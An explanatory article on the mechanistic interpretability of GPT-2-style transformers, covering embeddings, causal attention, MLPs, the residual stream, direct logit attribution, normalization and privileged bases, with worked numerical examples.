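# The GPT-Style Transformer Block in Mechanistic Interpretability: Embeddings, Causal Attention, MLPs and the Residual Stream

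## What a GPT-style model computes and what researchers want to explain

A GPT-style language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. It uses the transformer architecture, which *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) proposed for machine translation. A transformer is a stack of blocks with the same layout. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between positions in the text, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer, which transforms the information at each position separately. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on models of this family.

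Engineers design a GPT-style model's architecture and training procedure, but the steps by which the trained model completes a sentence come from training. Those steps are encoded in the millions or billions of numbers that training produces, and mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to recover them. The transformer's structure makes this easier because each layer adds its output to a running total, which researchers can separate into the contributions of individual layers.

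Much of the groundwork concerns GPT-2 small, the smallest of four model sizes that OpenAI described in 2019. Tran and Dang (2026), in *Pretraining and adapting a language model on a dependency-free stack*, say it has long served as a reference point because it can be trained on a modest budget and the published details are good enough to check the result against. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Transformer Explainer*, chose GPT-2 for an interactive teaching tool partly because its architecture resembles that of GPT-4 and later models.

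### Tokens, vectors and next-token training

The network receives text as tokens, which are words, word fragments or symbols from a fixed list called the vocabulary. A fixed program called a tokenizer cuts the text into these tokens. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues built GPT-2's vocabulary by starting from the 256 possible bytes and merging frequent sequences into longer units. Common words get their own token, rare words are split into several, and any string can be encoded. Unrestricted merging wasted vocabulary entries on variants such as "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?", so they barred merges between different kinds of characters. They made an exception for spaces, which is why many tokens begin with one. The finished vocabulary has 50,257 entries.

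Inside the network everything is a vector, an ordered list of numbers that one can also picture as an arrow in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. Most of the computation consists of multiplying vectors by matrices. Take the vector $x = (2, -1)$ and a matrix $W$ whose two columns are $(1, 0, 3)$ and $(4, 1, 0)$. Each entry of $x$ scales one column, and the scaled columns add up:

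$$Wx = 2\,(1, 0, 3) - 1\,(4, 1, 0) = (-2, -1, 6)$$

*Formulation*, a set of course notes by Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii (2024), describes the same operation with vectors written as rows, so the entries scale the rows of the matrix instead. Either way, the matrix turns a vector of one length into a vector of another. The operation is also linear, meaning that $W(x + y) = Wx + Wy$. Much of transformer interpretability relies on this identity. If a vector is a sum of several contributions, multiplying each contribution by the matrix and adding the results gives the same total as multiplying the whole vector.

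The dot product of two vectors with the same number of entries is the sum of the products of their matching entries. It is large when both vectors are long and point the same way, zero when they are at right angles, and negative when they are more than 90 degrees apart. Each entry of $Wx$ is the dot product of $x$ with one row of $W$, so multiplying $x$ by $W$ also compares $x$ with a fixed set of directions.

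At its output end the model has one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

With only three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Logits of 102, 101 and 100 would give the same probabilities, because a constant added to every logit cancels out of the fraction. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, and the ratio of two tokens' probabilities is $e$ raised to the difference of their logits. To explain why a model gives one token a higher probability than another, researchers therefore have to explain the difference between the two logits.

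Training sets the numbers in the matrices, which start out random, by running the model on a large body of text. At each position, the training program computes the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The program then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A model that spread its probability evenly over GPT-2's vocabulary would have a loss of about 10.8. Tran and Dang trained the GPT-2 small architecture from scratch on 9.91 billion tokens of web text and reached a loss of 3.26 on held-out text. At that loss, the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 26 tokens.

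This procedure doesn't specify grammar, facts or what each layer should compute. Any structure researchers find inside a trained model arose because it lowered the loss, or as a by-product of something that did.

### One prompt, from embedding to logits

Cho and colleagues use the prompt "Data visualization empowers", which GPT-2's tokenizer splits into the four tokens "Data", " visualization", " em" and "powers". GPT-2 small then processes these tokens as follows.

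The embedding matrix maps each token to a vector of 768 numbers. The model adds another 768-number vector for the token's position, because the starting vectors would otherwise contain no information about word order. The resulting four vectors, one per position, pass through twelve blocks, each of which updates all four. A final normalization then brings each vector to a standard scale. The unembedding matrix takes the dot product of each normalized vector with a direction for each vocabulary token, which gives 50,257 logits at each position. Softmax turns each set of logits into a probability distribution.

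The distribution at "powers" is the model's prediction for the fifth token. To generate text, a program picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the prompt and runs the model again. The other three distributions are also next-token predictions. At "Data", for example, the model predicts what follows "Data". These earlier predictions aren't needed to generate text, but training uses the predictions at every position, so one run on a passage of 1,024 tokens (the longest GPT-2 accepts) gives 1,024 predictions.

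This only works if no position has access to the answer. In a causal model, the attention layers let information flow only from earlier positions to later ones. In OpenAI's code, of which DagsHub hosts a copy, the attention layer scores every pair of positions, then replaces the score with minus ten billion wherever a position would receive information from a later one. Softmax, which attention also uses, gives such a score a weight of zero. As a result, the vectors at " visualization" are the same whatever text comes afterwards.

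The 2017 transformer had two stacks of six layers each, an encoder and a decoder, and only the decoder used a causal mask. The encoder processed the source sentence, in which each position could attend to every other. The decoder produced the translation one token at a time, and each of its layers had an extra attention component that drew on the encoder's output. GPT-style models are called "decoder-only" because they keep the decoder but drop the encoder and the attention component that depended on it. They treat the prompt and its continuation as one sequence.

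A model's parameters, or weights, stay the same for every prompt after training. Its activations are the values it computes afresh for a particular prompt, such as the four vectors after the third block. Some interpretability methods examine only weights and others only activations, which affects what researchers can establish with them.

### The block as two additions

Write $x$ for the vectors that enter a block. GPT-2's code computes

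$$x' = x + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{Norm}_1(x))$$

$$x'' = x' + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{Norm}_2(x'))$$

and passes $x''$ to the next block. Attention comes first. It works on a normalized copy of the vectors, and the block adds its output to the vectors themselves. The MLP layer then does the same with the updated vectors, so it has access to whatever attention has just brought in from other positions. *Deep learning for pedestrians* (2025), a step-by-step derivation of the transformer's mathematics, arrives at the same pair of equations.

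Because normalization precedes each layer, engineers call this a pre-norm block. Vaswani and colleagues had put normalization after the addition, as $\mathrm{Norm}(x + \mathrm{Attn}(x))$. Radford and colleagues moved it to the input of each layer and added the final normalization at the top of the stack. According to *NormFormer* (2021), pre-norm models can be trained with larger learning rates, need a shorter warm-up at the start of training and often perform better, though their early layers tend to receive larger gradients (the signals that adjust the weights) than their late ones. The change also makes the model easier to interpret, although that was not its purpose. Each layer of a pre-norm model only adds to the running total, which is not rescaled until the final normalization, whereas every layer of a post-norm model rescales the total itself.

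### Where the parameters are

GPT-2 small has 12 blocks and a width of 768. Each attention layer has 12 heads that work in parallel, each with 64 dimensions. Each MLP layer has 3,072 hidden units, called neurons, or four times the width.

| Part | Calculation | Parameters | Share of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token embedding (also the unembedding) | 50,257 × 768 | 38,597,376 | 31.0% |
| Position embedding | 1,024 × 768 | 786,432 | 0.6% |
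| Attention layers | 12 × 2,362,368 | 28,348,416 | 22.8% |
| MLP layers | 12 × 4,722,432 | 56,669,184 | 45.5% |
| Normalizations | 25 × 1,536 | 38,400 | under 0.1% |
| Total | | 124,439,808 | |

The total matches Tran and Dang's count but not the 117 million printed in the GPT-2 paper. OpenAI later acknowledged in the notes to its code that the original counts were wrong, but the smaller figure still appears in the literature.

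The MLP layer holds 4,722,432 of the 7,087,872 parameters in a single block, or 66.6%. This proportion follows from the design and hardly depends on the width $d$. Attention uses four $d \times d$ matrices (for queries, keys, values and output), which have $4d^2$ parameters in total. The MLP layer uses one matrix to expand the vector from $d$ to $4d$ dimensions and another to contract it again, which together have $8d^2$. Biases and normalizations add very little. Attention heads have been easier to understand than MLP layers, but an account of a model that covers only its attention heads leaves out about two thirds of the parameters in every block. However, a small matrix may matter more to a given prediction than a large one.

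The table lists no separate unembedding because GPT-2 uses the same matrix for the starting vectors and the output directions. *Deep learning for pedestrians* puts the total at about 163 million parameters if the matrices are separate. Even with a shared matrix, the embeddings make up nearly a third of the model. Their share is smaller in larger models because the blocks grow with the square of the width, while the embedding matrix grows only in proportion to it. In *A Night at the LLM Zoo* (2026), the share falls from 51.0% in a GPT-2 variant of width 512 to 31.6% in GPT-2 small and 14.8% in GPT-2 medium. A statistic averaged over all the weights of a small model may therefore mostly reflect its vocabulary embeddings.

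### What would count as an explanation

In one sense, this description is complete, because anyone with the model's 124 million weights can reproduce every output by arithmetic. But the weights and the arithmetic do not explain why the model completes one sentence with a name and another with a verb.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares mechanistic interpretability to reconstructing readable source code from a compiled program. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines it more modestly as the study of a model's internal computations, its activations and the parameters that produce them, in relation to its behaviour. Behavioural testing, by contrast, looks only at inputs and outputs. A partial account still counts as mechanistic interpretability under the survey's definition,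 and only one of the six research orientations it describes aims for complete understanding.

A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the model represents, such as the text being in French or a quotation still being open. Researchers usually treat a feature as a direction in activation space, and measure how strongly it is present by taking the dot product of the activations with that direction. Barez and colleagues don't specify the geometry, but they require that a feature's activation both predict the concept in question and affect what the model does. The second requirement matters because researchers may find information in the activations that no later layer uses. Even if adding a direction to the activations makes a model refuse requests, the model may also represent refusal in other ways.

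A circuit is a set of components and connections that together carry out an identifiable task. In a graph of the model's computation, where nodes are components or features and edges show the flow of information, a circuit is a part of the graph. Barez and colleagues distinguish two lines of work on circuits. In one, researchers look for a small set of heads and MLP layers that reproduces a capability across a dataset. In the other, they trace how features interact to produce one output for one input. Explanations from both can be incomplete, since a researcher may correctly identify an MLP layer that retrieves a fact about Paris but miss other parts of the network that contribute to the same answer. A correct account of a mechanism also doesn't necessarily give researchers reliable control over the behaviour.

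The way engineers write a computation can obscure the parts that an explanation needs. Elhage and colleagues point out that the usual descriptions of transformers mirror efficient code, and that when many equivalent descriptions exist, the fastest to run is unlikely to be the easiest to understand. For example, GPT-2's code embeds a token by looking up its entry in a table, which takes very little computation. Mathematically, this is the same as multiplying the embedding matrix by a vector with a 1 in the token's place and 0 everywhere else. Running it that way would take about 38.6 million multiplications per token, nearly all of them by zero. But the matrix form is more useful for analysis, because a researcher can multiply the embedding matrix with the model's other matrices and study what the product does to every token in the vocabulary at once.

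Attention heads offer a less extreme example. A head multiplies each vector by a matrix that shrinks it from 768 numbers to 64, and later by another that expands it back to 768. Together, the two steps take 98,304 multiplications per vector. A single merged matrix would have the same effect but require six times as many multiplications. It would be less efficient to run, but it would show in one object what the head copies from place to place. Such rewritings are exact, but researchers still need evidence that the resulting pieces mean anything to a human reader.

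Researchers gather that evidence in several ways, and the results do not always agree. Some read the weights directly, while others decode activations from intermediate layers or change them during a run to see how the output changes. Researchers have also retrained models with an altered block and replaced MLP layers with learned substitutes. They use newer architectures to test how far findings about GPT-2 apply to other models.

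## The residual stream, from embedding to unembedding

Elhage and colleagues call the running total at each token position the residual stream. They avoid the name "embedding", which many papers use, because they believe the vector often holds information about other tokens as well as the one at its position.

### The running sum

Write $e$ for the embedding of the token at some position and $p$ for its position vector. Write $a_l$ and $m_l$ for what the attention layer and the MLP layer of block $l$ add at that position. The stream starts as $e + p$. Block 1 turns it into $e + p + a_1 + m_1$, block 2 adds $a_2 + m_2$ to that, and after $L$ blocks the stream is

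$$x_L = e + p + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (a_l + m_l)$$

In GPT-2 small this is a sum of 26 vectors: the token embedding, the position vector, twelve attention outputs and twelve MLP outputs. The equation holds exactly for every prompt, whatever the model has learned, because it only restates the two additions in each block. But later terms depend on earlier ones. For example, attention layer 5 computes $a_5$ from a normalized copy of everything earlier layers have added, at this position and the positions before it.

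Most current models have no $p$ in the sum. They use rotary position embeddings, which act on the queries and keys inside each attention layer and leave the starting vector unchanged (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*). A few recent designs keep several streams per position, which changes the form of the sum.

### What a model with no layers can learn

Write $W_E$ for the embedding matrix, with one column per token, and $W_U$ for the unembedding matrix, with one row per token. Token $a$ starts out as the column $e_a$, and the logit for token $b$ is the dot product of the row $u_b$ with the final stream. (The final normalization complicates this, as do the position vectors, and both can wait.)

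Suppose an engineer removes all twelve blocks. The stream then goes straight from $W_E$ to $W_U$, and the logit for $b$ after $a$ is $u_b \cdot e_a$. All of these logits together form the matrix

$$W_U W_E$$

which has one entry for every ordered pair of tokens. Without attention, this model has nothing to go on except the current token. The best it can do is to learn how often each token follows each other token. In the language of statistics it is a bigram model, and training pushes $u_b \cdot e_a$ towards the logarithm of the probability that $b$ comes next after $a$, up to a constant for each $a$.

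The model can't match that table exactly. With GPT-2's vocabulary, the table has about 2.5 billion entries, while $W_E$ and $W_U$ together have about 77 million parameters, and every entry must be the dot product of two 768-dimensional vectors. The model therefore has to learn a compressed version of the table.

The same product appears inside every full-sized transformer. When the logit $u_b \cdot x_L$ is expanded using the running sum, the first term is $u_b \cdot e_a$, the contribution of the direct path from embedding to output, which bypasses every layer. Elhage and colleagues found that in larger models this path often covers bigrams that general grammatical rules miss, such as "Barack", which is often followed by "Obama".

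This also explains why $W_U$ is not the inverse of $W_E$, despite its name. Training rewards a high score for the next token, which usually differs from the current one. If unembedding undid embedding, $W_U W_E$ would be close to the identity matrix, and a model with no layers would predict "Barack" after "Barack".

### Tied and untied matrices

GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, which is called weight tying, so $u_b = e_b$. The direct path's logit for "Obama" after "Barack" is then $e_{\text{Obama}} \cdot e_{\text{Barack}}$. A dot product is the same in either order, so "Barack" after "Obama" gets the same logit. "Barack Obama" is far more common in real text than "Obama Barack", so the blocks in a tied model have to make the logits differ.

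In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) asked whether the shared matrix serves mainly as an embedding or as an unembedding. They compared two versions of the open model OLMo-1B, one trained with tied matrices and one with untied matrices. For each pair of matrices, they fitted a linear map from one set of token vectors to the other, then measured the cosine similarity of matching vectors (1 means the same direction, 0 means a right angle). The tied matrix had an average similarity of 0.719 to the untied model's unembedding and 0.525 to its embedding. A comparison of GPT-Neo and Pythia, two other open model families, gave 0.637 for the unembedding and 0.507 for the embedding.

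Their explanation is that the unembedding sits next to the loss and receives much larger training signals in the first few thousand steps, so it shapes the shared matrix before the embedding has much influence. The bias shrank when they scaled up the signals from the input side during training, which supports the explanation better than the similarities do. The two OLMo runs also used different versions of the training data. Still, GPT-2's starting vectors probably look more like output directions than an untied model's embeddings would, which matters when interpreting them.

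In the untied OLMo model, the similarity between the embedding and the unembedding was close to zero, and it rose only to a moderate 0.574 after the best linear map. The same token therefore has quite different directions at the two ends of the stream. Large models usually leave the two matrices untied. Lopardo and colleagues list Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and OLMo 2 as untied, and the Qwen3 family ties its matrices up to 4 billion parameters and unties them from 8 billion. Tying remains common in smaller models, and *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) gives Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 as examples.

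### Splitting a logit into contributions

Since the final stream is a sum, its dot product with any fixed direction is a sum too:

$$u_b \cdot x_L = u_b \cdot e + u_b \cdot p + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (u_b \cdot a_l + u_b \cdot m_l)$$

Each term is the amount that one component directly adds to the logit for $b$. Researchers call this calculation direct logit attribution and usually apply it to the difference between two logits, because only differences affect the probabilities. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) expresses this difference as a single dot product with $v = u_b - u_c$, the direction that separates the two candidate tokens. The logit difference equals the difference between the two log-probabilities, so outsiders can measure it when a company's interface reveals log-probabilities but no internals.

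To illustrate the method, suppose a model has a two-dimensional residual stream, one attention head, one MLP and no position vector. It must choose between "Paris", with unembedding direction (0, 1), and "London", with (1, 0). The direction that separates them is $v = (-1, 1)$.

| Component | Vector it adds | Paris logit | London logit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | −1 |
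| Head | (0.5, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| MLP | (−0.5, 2) | 2 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| Final stream | (1, 3) | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The embedding alone favours "London" by 1. The head moves the difference 0.5 towards "Paris" and the MLP another 2.5, for a total of 2 in favour of "Paris". A contribution can exceed the total, as the MLP's does here, when others have the opposite sign.

Large opposing contributions can also cancel inside a single component. In an example from *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026), direct logit attribution gives a model's final layer a contribution of only 0.7 logits to the margin between two tokens. Breaking that layer's output into features shows that those related to verifying and checking contribute 3.5 logits, but others, including features for "assume" and related verbs, cancel most of it. A component with a score near zero may therefore still be involved in the prediction.

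### What normalization leaves behind

The calculation so far has skipped the normalization between the final stream and $W_U$. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, and Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 use the simpler RMSNorm. For a stream with $d$ coordinates,

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} (x_i - \mu)^2}$$

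$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i^2}$$

Here $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are vectors that the model learns, and $\odot$ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. (Actual code also adds a tiny constant under the square root, to avoid dividing by zero.)

Most of this is linear and can merge with the matrix that comes next. Take a layer that multiplies its normalized input by $W$ and adds a bias $b$. Subtracting the mean is the same as multiplying by a fixed matrix, $M$, and multiplying by $\gamma$ is the same as multiplying by a matrix with $\gamma$ on its diagonal. So

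$$W\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x) + b = \big(W\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,M\big)\frac{x}{\sigma} + \big(W\beta + b\big)$$

A researcher can compute the two bracketed terms once, store them as the layer's new weights and bias, and discard $\gamma$, $\beta$ and the mean subtraction. Interpretability researchers call this folding, and it leaves the model's outputs unchanged. *Pre-RMSNorm and Pre-CRMSNorm Transformers* (2023) shows that one can also remove the mean from everything that enters the stream, because every layer of a pre-norm LayerNorm model subtracts the mean before using the stream. LayerNorm then does the same thing as RMSNorm, so the GPT-2 design becomes an RMSNorm design with no loss of accuracy.

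The division by $\sigma$ can't be folded into a fixed matrix, because $\sigma$ depends on the stream itself and so varies across positions and prompts. Heimersheim (2024) notes in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* that this makes it hard to interpret a direction in the stream as a change to the logits. Researchers usually work around this by treating $\sigma$ as a constant. For direct logit attribution, they divide every contribution by the $\sigma$ that the model used on the prompt. The contributions still add up to the true logit difference because they all share one divisor.

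In the example, with every entry of $\gamma$ equal to 1, the final stream (1, 3) has a root mean square of $\sqrt{(1 + 9)/2} \approx 2.236$. RMSNorm therefore cuts the logit difference from 2 to 0.894, and the shares become −0.447 for the embedding, 0.224 for the head and 1.118 for the MLP. (LayerNorm would make a poor example here, since in two dimensions it turns every stream into either (−1, 1) or (1, −1).)

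If we remove the MLP, we would predict a difference of 0.894 − 1.118 = −0.224 by subtracting its share. But the stream becomes (1.5, 1), whose root mean square is about 1.275, so the true difference is −0.5 / 1.275 = −0.392. The prediction has the right sign but is much too small in magnitude, because removing the MLP makes the stream shorter and the normalization then shrinks what is left by less than before.

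Chlenski and colleagues give an exact formula for the discrepancy. If an intervention changes the final stream from $h$ to $h'$, and $f$ is the normalization scale, the logit difference falls by

$$\underbrace{\frac{v \cdot (h - h')}{f(h)}}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{v \cdot h' \left(\frac{1}{f(h)} - \frac{1}{f(h')}\right)}_{\text{rescaling}}$$

For the MLP this gives 1.118 + 0.169 = 1.287, so the rescaling term is about 15% of the direct one. That is near the top of the 6.0% to 16.2% range that Chlenski and colleagues measured in Llama and Qwen models when they deleted one sentence at a time from yes/no reading-comprehension prompts. The rescaling term worked against the direct term in about half the cases, so it adds error without consistently pushing results one way. The range may not carry over to removing a whole layer, which is a different intervention from removing a sentence.

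Frozen scales have a second problem. If another layer in the example writes (1, 3), the vector the stream already holds, the stream doubles to (2, 6), its root mean square also doubles, and the logit difference stays at 0.894. Frozen-scale attribution still gives the new layer 0.447, half the total, although removing it would not change the logit difference. *READ* (2026) raises this problem for a video classifier whose blocks add to a stream in the same way. Its remedy starts from the part of the readout direction perpendicular to the stream, because a change along the stream has no effect after normalization. This removes 32–44% of the readout direction.

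Even that is accurate only for small changes. In the video model, a typical block moves the stream by 23.8% of its length, and the first block moves it by 97%. *READ* therefore averages the sensitivity over each block's entire update. Frozen-scale attribution is simpler and correctly divides up the logit the model produced, but measuring how much the logit depends on a layer requires a different calculation or an experiment.

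### Virtual weights between distant layers

The logits are only one destination for what a layer adds to the stream. Every later layer also takes its input from there, and the same algebra applies. Suppose an early MLP layer has neuron activations $h$ and adds $W_{\text{out}}\,h$ to the stream, and a later MLP layer begins by multiplying the stream by $W_{\text{in}}$. The early layer's share of the later layer's input is

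$$W_{\text{in}}\,(W_{\text{out}}\,h) = (W_{\text{in}} W_{\text{out}})\,h$$

apart from the later layer's normalization scale. Elhage and colleagues call the product $W_{\text{in}} W_{\text{out}}$ a set of virtual weights. The model's code never forms this matrix, but the two layers behave as if it connected them directly. It doesn't matter how many blocks lie in between, because those blocks only add further terms to the sum.

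Each virtual weight is the dot product of one neuron's output vector with a later neuron's input vector. If an early neuron writes (−0.5, 2) and a later one has the input vector (0, 1), the virtual weight is 2, and the first neuron excites the second. If the later neuron's input vector is (4, 1) instead, the virtual weight is −2 + 2 = 0, and the first neuron's direct output has no effect on it. Between two MLP layers of GPT-2 small, the full matrix of virtual weights has 3,072 rows and 3,072 columns. The model's 24 attention and MLP layers form 276 pairs, and only 23 of these are adjacent, so most of the possible direct connections between layers skip at least one layer.

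One can compute virtual weights from the parameters alone, without running the model on any text, so they can't show whether a connection matters in practice. The early neuron may never be active on the inputs where the later one is close to its threshold, or a layer in between may cancel the early neuron's output. The normalization scale is the same for everything that a layer takes in at one position, so it doesn't affect comparisons within that layer, but Elhage and colleagues warn that it makes paths through different sets of layers hard to compare.

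### More neurons than dimensions

All the information passed between layers has to fit into the stream's fixed number of dimensions. Two layers can communicate without disturbing others if they use a subspace, a set of directions, that the others don't use. An attention head in GPT-2 small can write to only 64 dimensions, so two heads may not overlap at all. A layer's output stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it by adding its negative.

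The residual stream has too few dimensions to give each neuron its own. A single MLP layer has four neurons for every dimension. Halfway through GPT-2 small's twelve blocks, 18,432 neurons have written to the stream and another 18,432 have yet to read from it. Elhage and colleagues calculate that at layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons on each side outnumber the dimensions by 100 to one. They conclude that the stream must hold many signals in superposition, in directions that overlap slightly, and that it will be unusually hard to interpret directly.

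Elhage and colleagues also looked for signs that models free up space in the residual stream. Some MLP neurons have output vectors almost opposite to their input vectors, so they subtract a direction from the stream when it is present. Some attention heads mostly attend to the current token and write roughly the negative of what they read. The researchers call these only hints of "memory management", since the components may delete information only under particular conditions and for some other purpose.

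Counting neurons shows only that the stream could be crowded. If few neurons are active at once, or if many carry the same information, the real load is much smaller than 100 to one. Removing dimensions is a more direct test. Thrash, Chen and Kolouri (2026) did this in *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* to make models cheaper to run. They removed 10% of the stream's directions from the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, choosing the ones whose removal should do the least damage. The model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 76.6% to 69.7%. With an older method that drops the directions with the least activity, it fell to 66.0%. Even the tenth of the stream judged least useful therefore contributed to the model's performance, though the loss was smaller in the two larger models they tested the same way.

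### Rotating the stream

It is tempting to look at one coordinate of the stream, say the 300th, and ask what it represents. There is a simple argument that the question has no answer. Choose any rotation $R$ of the stream's 768-dimensional space. Multiply everything that enters the stream by $R$, including the embeddings and the output matrix of every layer. Then multiply every matrix that takes its input from the stream by $R^{\top}$, the reverse rotation. Each layer now receives

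$$W_{\text{in}} R^{\top} (R x) = W_{\text{in}}\, x$$

which is what it received before. A quarter turn of the two-dimensional example sends the final stream from (1, 3) to (−3, 1), "Paris" from (0, 1) to (−1, 0) and "London" from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The logits are still 3 and 1. Every number in the stream has changed, and the model computes the same function.

A privileged basis is a set of axes that the architecture itself singles out. The hidden layer of an MLP has one because its nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, and a rotation would mix the neurons first. The residual stream has none, provided that the normalization commutes with rotations. Dividing by the root mean square does, because a rotation leaves a vector's length unchanged. The learned scales $\gamma$, which each apply to one coordinate, and the subtraction of the mean do not, so one must first fold them into the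 neighbouring weights. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) gives the proof for a whole block, and *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) shows why the argument needs rotations (or reflections). Without normalization, any invertible matrix would serve in place of $R$, but a matrix that stretches the stream changes its length, and therefore the factor that normalization divides by.

In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) multiplied random rotations into the matrices of a trained 200-million-parameter model, which they had built with a single learned scale in each normalization. The average loss on test data rose by a tiny amount relative to the baseline of about 3.02, and they attribute the increase to the limited precision of computer arithmetic. Engineers also rely on the fact that such rotations preserve a model's output. *QuaRot*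 (2024) rotates models so that their activations remain usable when stored in 4-bit numbers, and Thrash and colleagues rotate the stream so that the directions they want to delete line up with coordinates.

### Outlier coordinates in trained models

In practice, features spread unevenly over the coordinates, though they should spread evenly if coordinates are arbitrary. Tim Dettmers, who researches model compression, found coordinates in large transformers with values up to 20 times as large as any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah later found such outliers in their own models, in 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer.

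They measured the effect with kurtosis, a statistic that grows when a few values are far larger than the rest. The coordinates of a vector that points in a random direction follow a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. The trained model's activations had a kurtosis far above 3. After a random rotation, it was almost exactly 3, so the outliers lay along the coordinate axes.

The architecture can't explain this, so Elhage, Lasenby and Olah looked at training. Giving the normalization a single learned scale made no difference, and further experiments made low numerical precision an unlikely cause. The remaining candidate was Adam, the standard optimizer, which uses statistics on each parameter's gradient to adjust that parameter's step size separately. It therefore treats the arbitrary axes used to store the weights differently from all other directions.

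In *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus (2024) trained a 12-million-parameter model on children's stories to test this suspicion. With Adam, the excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) passed 100. With stochastic gradient descent, whose steps don't depend on the choice of axes, it stayed near zero, although the model needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. They concluded that Adam is the main cause.

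Results at a larger scale are less clear-cut. In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.4 billion parameters and measured an excess kurtosis of about 1,819 with Adam. Muon, an optimizer that doesn't rescale parameters one by one, did not remove the outliers on its own, and a run without any Adam still reached 361. The figure dropped to 0.04 only when they combined Muon with a single-scale normalization and an extra matrix next to the embeddings. The simplest explanation that also fits the earlier experiments is that Adam and the per-coordinate scales can each produce outliers, so removing only one may achieve little. *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) mentions that Muon is now used for large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V4. Outliers in these models may differ from those in models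 trained with Adam.

Some of these coordinates have an identifiable function. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (2025) reports that they generally serve to predict frequent tokens. So the rotation argument holds for what the architecture can express, but it does not show that the coordinates of a particular trained model are meaningless. It does mean that researchers need evidence for a specific coordinate before treating it as a unit, and that most features probably lie along other directions.

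### Linear with respect to what?

Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream as having "a deeply linear structure". They mean that each layer begins by applying a matrix to the stream and ends by applying another matrix and adding the result. This sets aside normalization, which can be folded into the adjacent weights except for a scaling factor. The computer scientist John Hewitt objects in a short note, *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, asking what the stream is supposed to be linear with respect to.

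The stream is certainly linear in the outputs of the layers, since it is their sum. Hewitt's complaint is that this gives researchers very little leverage. Suppose a researcher adds a vector $v$ to the stream after block $q$, as many methods for steering models do. At a later block $\ell$ the stream is

$$x'_{\ell} = x_{\ell} + v + \sum_{j=q+1}^{\ell} (\Delta a_j + \Delta m_j)$$

where $\Delta a_j$ and $\Delta m_j$ are the changes in what the layers after $q$ write, now that their input is different. The vector $v$ is still there in full. But the changes pass through normalization, attention and the nonlinear function in each MLP, so the sum at the end can be large and bears no simple relation to $v$.

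The "Paris" example shows how far off the simple prediction can be. We again ignore normalization and assume the MLP has a single neuron. Its activation equals the stream's second coordinate when that is positive and zero otherwise, and the MLP writes (−0.5, 2) times this activation. After the embedding and the head, the stream is (1.5, 1), so the activation is 1 and the MLP writes (−0.5, 2), as before. The head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit difference of 2, so the simple prediction is that the difference would be 1.5 without the head. But without the head, the second coordinate and the activation are both 0, and the difference is −1. The head's total effect is therefore 3, six times its direct contribution. The effect is also not proportional to the change in the head's output. Reversing the output is twice as large a change as deleting it, but it lowers the difference only a little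 further, to −1.5.

Hewitt adds that a network without residual connections is linear in its layers' outputs in the same trivial sense, since its final state is 1 times the last layer's output plus 0 times the output of every other layer. This is correct, but in such a network only the last layer contributes directly to the logits, and only neighbouring layers are directly connected. A transformer has a direct path from every layer to the logits and to every later layer, and researchers can inspect the weights along these paths. This makes the linear structure more useful for analysis than Hewitt allows, although the advantage is limited to direct effects.

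One of his supporting arguments doesn't apply to GPT-2. He writes the MLP layer with a normalization on its output and infers that what the layer adds to the stream isn't linear even in its own neurons' activations. GPT-2 is a pre-norm model and doesn't normalize that output, so the layer adds exactly the sum of its neurons' output vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation, plus a constant bias.

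Hewitt's main point is right, though. The additive structure doesn't guarantee how a change at one layer will affect later ones. For instance, it can't justify applying the unembedding to the stream at an intermediate layer, because the remaining layers are not linear. Hewitt accepts that such readings, and additive interventions, often work to some extent. He suggests that residual connections may make it easier for a model to learn functions on which these methods work, and asks researchers to defend each method by its results, not by the architecture.

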